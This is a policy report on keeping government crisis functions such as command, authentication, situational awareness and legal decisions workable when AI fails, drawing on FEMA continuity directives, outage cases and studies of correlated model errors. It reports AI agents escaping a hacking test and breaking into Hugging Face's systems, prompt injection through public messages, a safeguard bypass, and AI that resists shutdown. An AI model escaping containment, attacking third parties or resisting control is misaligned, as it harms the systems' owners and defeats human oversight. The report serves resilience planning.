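# Which government crisis functions should remain independent of AI systems

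## Crisis functions and what independence from AI means

A crisis function is a task that a government must keep performing in an emergency, such as giving orders, verifying them, knowing what is happening or deciding what the law allows. Governments have long planned to keep such tasks going through war, floods and power cuts. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds a dependency to those plans, because officials now use it to watch for emergencies, brief leaders, draft orders and handle calls. An AI system can fail or come under suspicion during the same emergency that officials are using it to manage. A function is independent of AI if people can still perform it when that happens.

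Suppose that hospitals in several cities start losing prescription records overnight. The national crisis team uses an AI service to condense several hundred incoming reports into a two-page brief for ministers. The six o'clock brief is well written and gives a faulty database update as the cause. At half past six, the team gets a call from an engineer at the company that runs the service. The engineer says that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on other computers) built on the same model had access to the hospital systems and may have altered the records, but nobody yet knows whether they did. The brief may be right, but it may also omit the reports that point to the agents, and the only quick way to check several hundred reports is to put them through the service again.

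If the team turns the service off, people will have to read the reports, but those who used to do so have moved to other jobs. If the team leaves it on, ministers will judge an AI system from text that the same system produced. The company owns the logs that might settle the matter. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, private companies normally control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, and governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they cannot see.

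The hospital case is invented, but planners already work with similar cases. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. They argue that planners can use this scenario to work out who would detect the model, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers could stop it, without estimating how likely the scenario is. The briefing case also raises the question of what tools those people would be using at the time.

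### How governments list what must not stop

The United States has an explicit list. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024), a directive from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, sorts the work of the executive branch into layers. The widest layer is government functions, meaning whatever a statute, regulation or presidential directive requires an agency to do. The ones that serve an agency's core mission and cannot wait, even in an emergency, are its mission essential functions. Some of these must run continuously because the eight National Essential Functions depend on them. The eight are very broad:

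1. keeping constitutional government working, in all three branches
2. providing visible leadership and keeping the public's trust
3. defending the country against its enemies
4. maintaining relations with foreign nations
5. protecting against threats to the homeland and bringing perpetrators to justice
6. responding to the domestic consequences of an attack or other incident
7. stabilising the economy and confidence in the financial system
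8. providing for national health, safety and welfare

For each essential function, an agency sets a maximum tolerable downtime, the longest disruption it can allow before the mission suffers unacceptably. It then records the staff, equipment, information and sites the function needs, and the outside suppliers it relies on. The agency must be able to perform all its essential functions within 12 hours of activating its continuity plan, and to sustain them for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume. The 30-day requirement matters for AI because a few experienced officers can read reports without AI for one night, but doing so for a month requires enough trained people to work in shifts.

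FEMA's companion directive, *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024), warns that plans for restoring computer systems are commonly mistaken for continuity plans, though they leave out how the agency will keep performing its functions during the disruption. The same distinction applies to AI. A contract that requires a supplier to restore an AI service within four hours is only a recovery plan, because it doesn't cover how staff will do the work during those four hours. Staff will need records to do that work, so FEMA wants agencies to plan other ways of reaching essential records, such as hard copies on site, even if they keep everything electronically.

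The risk scoring is less well suited to AI. FEMA offers a simplified formula:

Risk = Likelihood × Consequence, where Consequence = Vulnerability × Impact

Planners can score likelihood, vulnerability and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, giving a risk score from 1 to 125. The sample impact scale measures interruption, so a function scores 5 if it stops for longer than its tolerable downtime and 1 if it carries on normally. A corrupted AI brief might have a likelihood of 2 and a vulnerability of 4. Because the brief arrives on time, its impact on the sample scale is 1 and its risk is 8. If planners instead score the damage to the minister's decision, the impact could be 5 and the risk 40. FEMA allows the second approach, since agencies must set performance standards for each output and may adapt the formula, but planners have to think to include accuracy in those standards.

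The status of the American list in 2026 is uncertain. The two directives carry out an older presidential policy, PPD-40. A memorandum on national continuity policy followed on 19 January 2025, and two months later the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) ordered a review of that memorandum. The order also called the National Essential Functions and five similar schemes "overlapping and overbroad", and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes. No public replacement seems to have appeared, so the 2024 directives remain the fullest guide to how American agencies plan.

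The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, does not list the eight functions. It states that the President must always be able to carry out his constitutional duties and separately promotes "trustworthy" American AI, but it does not address whether he should be able to carry out those duties without AI. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a memorandum from the same month requires agencies to ensure that no company or other body can, without prior permission, switch off, weaken or alter the AI that American forces rely on. This requirement guards against a supplier cutting off the AI, but it does not help an officer who has begun to distrust the system while it is still running.

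Australia organises its planning by hazard. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024) gives each identified hazard a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a lead senior official. For example, the minister responsible for emergency management leads on bushfires, cyclones and earthquakes, and the National Emergency Management Agency coordinates. Ministers keep their statutory powers throughout a crisis. Version 4.1, a September 2025 update, made only minor administrative changes and was still the current edition in August 2026.

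The framework's definition of a crisis includes "technology-caused" events, so the briefing case would qualify, but it is unclear who would lead the response. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an opinion article, warns that the government could default to its arrangements for cyber incidents. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* makes the same case and gives the definition of a cyber incident as one that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. If nobody broke in and the model left forty reports out of a summary, officials could take some time to agree on whether that was a cyber incident.

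For this subject, a list of crisis functions is a better starting point than a list of hazards, because officials can use it before they know what kind of emergency they have, and an AI failure can accompany a flood as easily as a cyberattack. Once they do know, a list of hazards settles who is in charge. The United Kingdom plans partly by hazard and partly by function. *The Little Amber Book* describes a lead government department for each emergency, and Mengesha and colleagues report that a national assessment in 2026 covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. Their own method for AI crises rates a capability on whether it applies, whether the government could deploy it in time, whether it is necessary, how well it works and what side effects it has. The method has no separate criterion for dependence on the failing AI, though a careful rater might catch this when assessing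 deployment.

### The four functions

The functions that matter most for AI dependence are steps within nearly every essential function on lists like FEMA's. Command authority produces an order, a decision to act from someone entitled to make it. Authentication produces proof that the order is real, so that the duty officer who receives it can tell it from a forgery. Situational awareness produces a picture of events that is recent and accurate enough to act on. Legal decision-making produces a finding by an accountable official that the law permits what the order requires.

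These functions can fail separately. A verified, legal order will still send ambulances to the wrong city if it is based on wrong information about where they are needed.

### Three grades of independence

FEMA's directive gives as an example of an essential output a report that supports decisions on declaring a major disaster. The President must have it within two hours of the event. Producing this report is a convenient task for comparing degrees of independence from AI.

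Under exclusion, the strictest grade of independence, AI takes no part in the function, even in normal times. Under a kept fallback, staff use AI daily, but the agency keeps the people, records and tools needed to run the function without it. Under human approval, the weakest grade, AI prepares the work and a person must approve it. This is often called "human in the loop".

| Grade | Ordinary disaster | AI service down or under suspicion |
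| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusion | Duty staff gather reports by phone and radio and write the text themselves | Nothing changes |
| Kept fallback | AI drafts and staff check; in regular drills the staff do the whole job by hand | Staff switch to the manual method and meet the two hours, probably with a thinner report |
| Human approval | AI drafts; a senior officer reads and signs | The officer has no draft, or has one that there is no time to check |

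Human approval protects against a bad draft when the officer can recognise that it is bad. It doesn't provide a second way to produce the report, so in the briefing case ministers would still have had nothing else to go on. The common phrase "humans in the loop" blurs the difference between approving AI output and being able to work without it. In *Keeping humans in the loop*, Kates and Martuscello call for more than approval. They say emergency managers should keep the ability to do tasks manually or by some other method, which this report calls a kept fallback. They add that many of the most robust AI tools still depend on a connection to a cloud service.

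A manual fallback only helps if someone decides to use it in time. That decision is easy when the AI service stops working. But if the service is faulty and still produces plausible reports, an officer has to distrust it early enough to leave time for the manual work. If a disaster report is due in two hours and takes ninety minutes to write by hand, the officer has thirty minutes to decide.

The fallback also has to be separate enough that a single failure would not disable both it and the primary system. FEMA tells planners to ask whether an alternate site is isolated from the primary one in distance, power and water. A site three hundred miles away with its own power supply would pass on distance and power, but if its staff used the same AI service as the primary site, an outage of that service could stop work at both sites.

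Grades of independence apply to individual tasks, so the work behind a single report can involve more than one grade. For example, an agency might let AI sort incoming messages, with a fallback in place, but exclude it from the paragraph that recommends a declaration.

### What counts as AI-free

Independence from AI has to allow the use of computers, because hardly any government could work without them. Ordinary software, encryption and radio all count as AI-free. Ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet, a database or a map display, follows rules its programmers wrote. The AI systems at issue here get their behaviour from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a very large number of values until the outputs fit the examples. Engineers cannot simply read off from those values what the system will do with a new case. Encryption belongs with ordinary software because a cipher follows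 published arithmetic, and the check on a digitally signed message either passes or fails.

Equipment without AI also fails. FEMA attributes most software incidents to human error or accidental misconfiguration. But staff can usually trace such a fault to a rule or a setting, and there is no particular reason to expect it to coincide with a fault in the AI service.

The hard cases are equipment that contains machine learning but that few people think of as AI. FEMA's examples of cyber assets that a function may depend on include smartphones, phone systems, building security and vehicle controls, and any of them might contain a trained component. A ministry that applied "AI-free" strictly could have to give up all of these and rely on paper and messengers.

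A workable rule is to classify a component by what it does for the function. A component counts as AI if an error in it could change what the order says, whether staff accept the order as genuine, what the situation picture shows or what the legal decision permits. If the component only carries or protects the work, the function can still count as AI-free, provided that staff can switch the component off or bypass it.

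Phone networks mostly count as independent of AI. An operator may use machine learning to shift traffic between masts, but this doesn't change the words of a call. It could still drop the call, which is a reason to keep a radio as backup. Live transcription or translation makes the call dependent on AI, because a trained model supplies the words that the listener acts on.

Office software is harder to classify because one program may have both AI and non-AI features. Typing a brief in a word processor doesn't involve AI, but pressing its "summarise" button does. A continuity plan therefore has to name features as well as products, and somebody has to check the settings after each update. A trained spam filter counts as AI for situational awareness because it could hide a message from a flooded county and so change officials' picture of events. An unfiltered mailbox or a phone number to ring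 is an easy remedy.

Whether a function can use AI security tools and still count as AI-free depends on the function. Command authority can remain AI-free even if a machine-learning malware scanner protects the computer on which an official drafts an order, because the official can move to another computer if the scanner wrongly locks the first. Some login systems, however, use a trained model to score how suspicious a user's behaviour looks, and refuse entry above a threshold. Authentication that relies on this score is not AI-free, because deciding whom to admit is the function itself.

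An agency can reasonably treat a program written by an AI system as ordinary software once staff have tested it and locked the version, because it then runs by set rules without using a model. But if the agency would need the same AI system to repair the program during a crisis, it still depends on that system in a way that is harder to see.

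## How a crisis and its responders can fail together

A shared failure, which engineers call a common-cause failure, occurs when one cause disables both a system and its backup, or both a system and the people repairing it. For a crisis team that relies on AI, there are five possible causes: an outage, silent degradation, compromise or misbehaviour of the AI system, withdrawal of the service by a vendor or a state, and a shutdown that the responders order themselves. Planners have to consider each cause separately, because a backup that works for one may be useless for another. For example, a contract with a second AI company helps in most outages, but not when the government has shut down the data centres.

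### Outage

An outage is the easiest failure to notice because the service stops working. It becomes a shared failure when the tools staff would use instead also fail. Three large outages in November 2026 show how this can happen, though none began with an AI system failing.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Outlook (email), Teams (meetings and messages) and AI assistant Copilot failed together around the world on 11 November. Microsoft blamed a failed server upgrade and a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and it ruled out AI as the cause. An office that used Copilot to summarise incoming reports could have lost the summaries and the inbox at once, leaving staff unable to read the reports themselves.

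Two days later a telecommunications fault disrupted aircraft communications and radar data, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, found that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre cable had made the problem worse. The resulting flood of messages overwhelmed the network. The FAA had backup communications, but they ran on the same network, as Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work*.

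The FAA had extended SMART, an AI system for planning air traffic, to the whole country three days earlier. Officials did not link SMART to the fault. The agency told Edwards (2026) that it had no indication of a cyberattack (*FAA ground stop has exposed just how vulnerable US is to sabotage*). *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that officials saw no connection with the Microsoft outage.

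Airlines took much longer to recover than the FAA did. Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*, counts nearly 18,000 cancellations and describes how ground crews' use of radios and paper slowed the recovery. Paper works without a network, but crews can process far fewer flights with it, so planners who rely on a manual method have to decide beforehand which work will wait.

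The National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified communications on 17 November, during what it called scheduled maintenance. This is the only one of the three outages with a reported, though indirect, link to AI. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up after this patching. The administration saw "zero" indication that the month's outages were connected or that hostile actors had caused them.

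An agency that had excluded AI from every crisis function could still have lost its email on 11 November. Independence from AI does not protect against a faulty router, so agencies also need ordinary continuity planning.

### Silent degradation

In silent degradation, an AI system keeps answering on time and in the usual form while its answers become wrong. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives two common causes. The cases reaching the system may have drifted from those it learned from, or the supplier may have changed the underlying model. In Shelby's example, a bank that uses a model to score loan applications moves into a new group of customers. The model still scores every application within its time limit, and every availability monitor shows normal service, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well.

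British financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes unacceptable. A tolerance measured only in time would not capture the bank's problem, just as FEMA's sample impact scale does not capture a brief that is on time but wrong. Shelby therefore wants firms to set a limit on error as well, and to monitor the inputs and how well the outputs match what later happens.

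An emergency can cause this kind of failure by itself. Suppose a model that ranks emergency calls by urgency was trained on several years of calls from ordinary nights. A chemical plant starts leaking, and two hundred people call to report a mild headache. A mild headache belongs at the bottom of the list on an ordinary night, so the model puts all two hundred calls there, even though the leak has made that ranking wrong.

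Shelby's remedy is harder to apply in a crisis than in a bank, because a bank eventually finds out who repaid their loans, while a crisis team may have to act before anyone knows the right answer. Checking a random sample by hand is a partial substitute. If an AI service has wrongly left 40 of 400 reports out of a brief, an officer who compares 20 randomly chosen reports with the brief has about an 88% chance of finding at least one omission. Running the whole batch through the service again is less informative. Shelby notes that AI systems may give different outputs for identical inputs, so the officer could get two different briefs and have no way to tell which is right.

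### Compromise and misbehaviour

An attacker who gains influence over an AI system can choose which answers to corrupt. One way to gain this influence is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the system will read. A crisis team is exposed to this because it has to accept messages from the public. The danger grows if the system can also take actions such as sending alerts or changing records, since it may carry out the instructions before a person sees them.

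Sampling is much less effective against an attacker than against drift. If the attacker needs to suppress only one report out of 400, an officer who checks 20 at random has a 5% chance of picking it.

AI systems can also do harm without an attacker. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and then reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

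Hugging Face's defenders included AI agents as well as a human security team, so the case partly supports using AI in a response. But until OpenAI traced the intrusion, the defenders did not know that the attacker was an AI, or whose it was. A government in that position could not be sure that its own AI service was unrelated to the attack, so it would face the same choice as the crisis team in the invented hospital case.

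### Withdrawal by a vendor or a state

Somebody can also decide to withdraw a working AI service. The clearest case so far involved two Claude models made by the American company Anthropic. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order took effect immediately,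 and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American users, whom the order did not cover.

The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and it argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

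Access returned in stages, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July, though customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement between the company and the administration a fragile truce.

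The public went without Fable 5 for 19 days. An American agency that relied on it for an essential function would have needed a fallback for most of FEMA's 30-day continuity period. When the service returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers them instead. An agency that had tested its procedures on 10 June would have been wise to test them again in July.

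The suspension would have done more damage if it had taken all of Anthropic's models offline. The other models stayed online throughout, and many users could presumably make do with them. Those users would have had no fallback if they had an irreducible dependency, meaning reliance on an AI system that has no working substitute.

Responders are especially likely to lose access to a model in a crisis that involves AI, because a government that suspects the model has a reason to suspend it while they are using it. The White House's rule that suppliers cannot switch off military AI without permission would not prevent this, because the government itself would be ordering the suspension. Other countries are even more exposed, because a foreign government can make the decision for them. A ministry can also cut off its own staff, as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude.

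### Shutdown ordered by the responders

Stopping an AI that is out of control may require responders to switch off systems they are using themselves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for the worst cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. The first step is containment, which means cutting AI off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to run. The framework has three classes of measure, and each successive class deprives both the AI and the responders of more.

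| Class | What the authorities restrict or shut down | What a crisis team could lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Targeted systems, up to a single data centre | Any AI service that runs there |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud regions, parts of the network or all of it | AI, email, shared files and internet calls |
| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Most things without their own power supply, while food, water and medical care are also failing |

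Gruetzemacher's framework separates accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. For accidents, such as automated systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, it recommends circuit breakers. These work like the automatic halts on a stock exchange, and operators can reset them quickly. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the system by default. A crisis team could therefore lose its network without warning and without anyone deciding to disconnect it.

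Officials facing an AI that resists control would authorise harsher measures step by step and keep each one until they had verified that it was safe to lift, which could take a long time. Gruetzemacher warns that reconnecting everything before removing the threat would put the responders back where they started, and that the only certain method may be to leave some systems off indefinitely. A crisis team also cannot assume that officials would spare its network, because they may not know which computers the AI is using and may have to disrupt computers indiscriminately.

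A fallback for this kind of failure must do more than avoid AI. Staff can't open a spreadsheet stored in a cloud region that the government has shut down, even though a spreadsheet is ordinary software. They would need local copies, equipment with its own power, and a way to communicate that doesn't use the public network.

The framework is theoretical, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between its classes are vague. He also acknowledges that it doesn't cover international coordination, or how officials would detect the problem or verify that it was over. The last gap matters here because officials would have to decide whether to reconnect the networks while the networks that normally bring them information were off.

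One part of the argument applies even if such incidents are very unlikely. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can withstand it. A minister who cannot give orders or follow events without the network has a strong reason to leave it on.

### Why a second AI model is an imperfect backup

A second model from another company is the cheapest remedy, and it works well against some kinds of failure. It can take over when one supplier has an outage or withdraws a product, provided the two models don't share a cloud service or login system. It doesn't help if the responders have shut down the network. Its value against silent degradation and compromise depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

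Software engineers once had a similar hope for ordinary programs. They proposed that several teams write the same program separately and that the majority output be used, assuming the teams would make different errors. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this assumption. They ran a million tests on 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written from one specification. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Later work traced such overlaps to programmers reading an ambiguous specification in the same way or choosing similar designs.

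Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, applied the idea to language models, the kind of AI that writes text and code. They studied programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time on average, and a vote among five raised this to 91%, less than half the improvement that five independent programs would have achieved. When all the programs came from the same model, voting delivered less than 30% of the possible gain.

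*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of models' mistakes, examined answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. When a team uses one model to check another, disagreement between the two alerts staff to a possible error. The dangerous cases are those where both models give the same wrong answer, because nothing alerts the staff.

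Changing supplier made little difference. With other characteristics held equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so progress in AI may be making a second model's opinion less useful.

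Most newer measurements also find that different AI models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

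Several things could explain the overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and test against the same standard questions. An attacker can exploit the shared text by planting false material where several companies will collect it. Tricks that fool one model also often work on others.

Planners who want a second model should therefore measure how much its mistakes overlap with the first model's. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checker from a different model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it was meant to complement. The most helpful checker was the one whose errors differed most, and it came from the same family. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison covered only six arrangements. *Don't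 Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. Choosing the most accurate models would be optimal if they erred independently, but when their errors overlap, a less accurate and more varied group can do better. Any measurement of overlap is valid only until a supplier updates one of the models.

None of these studies used emergency reports, and some tested models that are now old. They still give good reason to doubt that a second model is an independent check, and a supplier who claims that it is should have to show it.

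### Putting numbers on shared failure

Reliability engineers have a standard formula for two systems with some failures in common, known as the beta-factor model. Call each system a channel. Suppose that each fails with probability p when staff need it, and that a share b of those failures comes from a cause that disables both channels. Then:

Probability that both fail = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term, bp, is the chance that both channels fail from a common cause. Each channel also has a chance (1 − b)p of failing for its own reasons, and squaring that gives the chance that both happen to fail separately in the same emergency.

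If two AI models each fail 1% of the time and share a tenth of their failures (p = 0.01 and b = 0.1), the chance that both fail is about 0.0011, with 0.001 from common causes and 0.000081 from coincidence. Suppose the second model is replaced with staff who fail five times as often, or 5% of the time, but for reasons unrelated to the AI. The chance that both the remaining model and the staff fail is then 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, which is less than half the risk with two models.

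| Backup for an AI model that fails 1% of the time | Times both fail in 10,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Second model, no failures in common (b = 0) | 1 |
| Second model, 4% in common (b = 0.04) | 5 |
| Second model, 10% in common (b = 0.1) | 11 |
| Second model, 50% in common (b = 0.5) | 50 |
| Independent staff who fail 5% of the time | 5 |

The 1% and 5% failure rates are illustrative, not measurements of a real service or team. The second model does better if fewer than about 4% of failures are shared by both models, which may be realistic for plain outages at two well-separated companies.

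The example's value of b = 0.1 looks optimistic for wrong answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that grade other models' answers, reports an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models in one group. If two channels each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation r, both fail with probability p² + rp(1 − p). With p = 0.01 and r = 0.24, that gives about 25 joint failures in 10,000 emergencies, more than twice as many as in the example. The correlation comes from tasks on which models err far more than 1% of the time, so it may not apply exactly to channels that fail this rarely.

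The figure for human staff depends just as heavily on the assumption of independence. The staff are a better backup than the second model in the example as long as they fail in less than about 11% of the emergencies where the AI has already failed. That rate would be 5% if their failures were independent of the AI's, but a 6% chance that whatever disabled the AI also disables them would remove nearly all of their advantage.

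The staff who are meant to take over when an AI system fails could fail with it for many ordinary reasons. A flood that cuts off the data centre may also keep the night shift at home. The staff may be reading the same corrupted data feed as the AI, or they may have had too little practice to do the work by hand. Some may quietly use an AI tool on their own phones to get through the reports, so their work would depend on AI too. And if the system fails without any visible sign, the staff may never learn that they should take over.

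## How to decide which functions need a path without AI

No government can afford to keep people ready to take over every task that AI now does, so officials have to choose. Two methods from the summer of 2026 can help them, although Shelby wrote one for financial firms that depend on AI, and Mengesha and colleagues wrote the other for governments facing a crisis that AI has caused.

### Rating each dependency

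In Shelby's method, a firm first lists the AI components that each important service relies on. The list is often incomplete, because a purchased product can contain AI, or a team can add a model to its workflow without telling whoever keeps the list.

The firm then rates each component on criticality, meaning how much the component's failure would harm the service, and on substitutability, meaning how easily the service could continue without it. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could fall back on something poorer, such as manual work or fixed rules, and stay within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback. The two ratings put the component in one of four tiers.

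| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the component, and rehearse doing so |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch that no critical service comes to depend on it |
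| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

In the invented hospital case, the briefing service belonged in Tier 1 because the people who used to read incoming reports had moved to other jobs. Before they moved, it would have been in Tier 2. Shelby warns that the same could happen at a bank whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions. The assistant is in Tier 2 because a staffed contact centre could take over, but the bank will be tempted to shrink the centre because the assistant works so well.

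A fallback can be a set of fixed rules rather than a person. Another of Shelby's banks has replaced its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a trained model. The bank could return to the rules if it kept them up to date, but if it deleted them, the model is in Tier 1.

Next, the firm sets its limit on error. It can apply the limit by giving the model test cases with known answers and switching to the fallback when the model gets too many wrong. Shelby concedes that monitoring is much harder when the model belongs to an outside supplier who may change it without notice. The firm can still run test cases on a supplier's model, but they only catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for.

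Firms neglect the fallback more often than any other step. Shelby's central claim is that a fallback which is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Many firms name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. In his view, it protects them only if the people are on the payroll, can still do the work without the AI and practise often enough to stay good at it. Otherwise the dependency is irreducible, even if the firm's register records it differently.

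Staff also need to practise switching to a fallback. *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call handling failures*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a breakdown in 2023 at BT, which connects 999 callers to the emergency services. When calls began to drop one morning, BT's first attempt to switch to its disaster recovery platform failed because the instructions were poor and the team did not know the procedure. A fault that had affected some calls became a total outage, and BT took until 08:50, more than an hour later, to move the traffic across. AI played no part in this, but a team that has never run a call centre without its AI could make the same mistake.

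Finally, the firm repeats the exercise for each supplier, because one AI company may support several minor services that together matter a great deal.

### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues start from what a government would have to do in a crisis. They use capability-based planning, which is already common in defence and homeland security. Planners imagine a wide range of emergencies and look for abilities that would be useful in many of them, instead of preparing for the emergency that seems most likely. A capability here is an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI model that is already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities to compare with nearly thirty scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, someone uses AI to concentrate power, or AI contributes to a biological or cyber threat.

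For each scenario, a capability faces three yes-or-no tests, which the authors call gates:

- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for it.
- **Deployable:** a competent government could use it in time without special preparation.
- **Necessary:** it has no realistic substitute, so the response fails without it.

Raters also score the action on two three-point scales. The effectiveness scale runs from making no difference to changing the course of the crisis. The externalities scale covers harm done by the action itself, from money and effort spent at the low end to damage that lasts for years at the high end.

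A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities. The most relevant rule here is to prioritize capabilities that are necessary and at least partly effective. These resemble Shelby's irreducible components in having no substitute, but they are things the government does.

In the pilot, loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, so a gap in one could make the whole response fail. Biological scenarios needed few. This evidence is weak because 52 of the 65 capabilities had no rating, none had more than two, and the researchers did the rating themselves. They consider the resulting ranking tentative.

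Suppose a response needs 12 capabilities, and each has a 95% chance of working without AI. If the chances are independent, all 12 will work only 54% of the time. The risk is worrying even if the real number of capabilities is well below 12. An agency that checks only its most important capability and finds a good fallback has therefore not learned much about whether the whole response would work.

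When rating a capability in the pilot, Mengesha and colleagues assume that the capabilities feeding into it are missing and that those after it work. Planners could borrow this convention and assume that any AI feeding into a function is missing. This would help with a gap in the method, which has no criterion for whether a function depends on the failing system.

### Five questions for any function

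The questions below combine the two methods and add one about the AI's own role in the crisis. The set is this report's own, and no agency has tested it.

1. How bad is a wrong result?
2. Can anyone reverse it?
3. How soon does someone need it?
4. Could the AI be party to the crisis?
5. Can people still do the work at the required volume?

The answer to the second question depends partly on design. Perez proposes that the law require a delay between certain instructions to an AI agent and their irreversible effects. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a deleted file would stay recoverable. An agency that can build in such a delay can safely use more AI.

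Urgency determines how ready the fallback must be. If someone needs a result within two minutes, there is no time to call in staff, so people who can do the work must already be on shift. They may also have to keep doing it for a long time. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system went wrong, and says every system should have a plan for that period before anyone uses it.

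The AI could be part of the crisis if the function involves detecting, investigating or restraining AI systems, or if an attacker who controlled the model would gain by changing the function's output. Planners only need a plausible way for this to happen, even if they think it unlikely.

Managers may be too optimistic about the last question, because the staff who once did the work are often still employed there. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models mathematically how skills fade when people delegate them. In the model, a society that has fully handed a skill to AI cannot recover it through policy alone if it loses the AI. People in the model are most vulnerable when the AI is perfectly reliable, because they never get any practice. The model can't show how fast a real dispatcher forgets, but it supports running a drill to answer the question rather than relying on opinion.

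The first four answers point to a grade of independence. If more than one row applies, the strictest applies.

| Answers | Grade |
|---|---|
| A wrong result does little harm or is easy to reverse, and the work can wait for weeks | Human approval is enough |
| A wrong result does serious harm, or the work cannot wait | Kept fallback |
| A wrong result does serious harm that nobody can reverse, and the AI could be party to the crisis | Exclusion |

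The agency can then use the question about volume to check whether it can provide that grade. Deciding whether to disconnect a data centre that may be running a rogue model requires exclusion, and a handful of officials can do this because the decision is rare. Condensing several hundred reports for ministers requires a kept fallback, which takes a trained team. Malicious network traffic has to be blocked faster than people can act, however many there are, so the fallback must be software with fixed rules.

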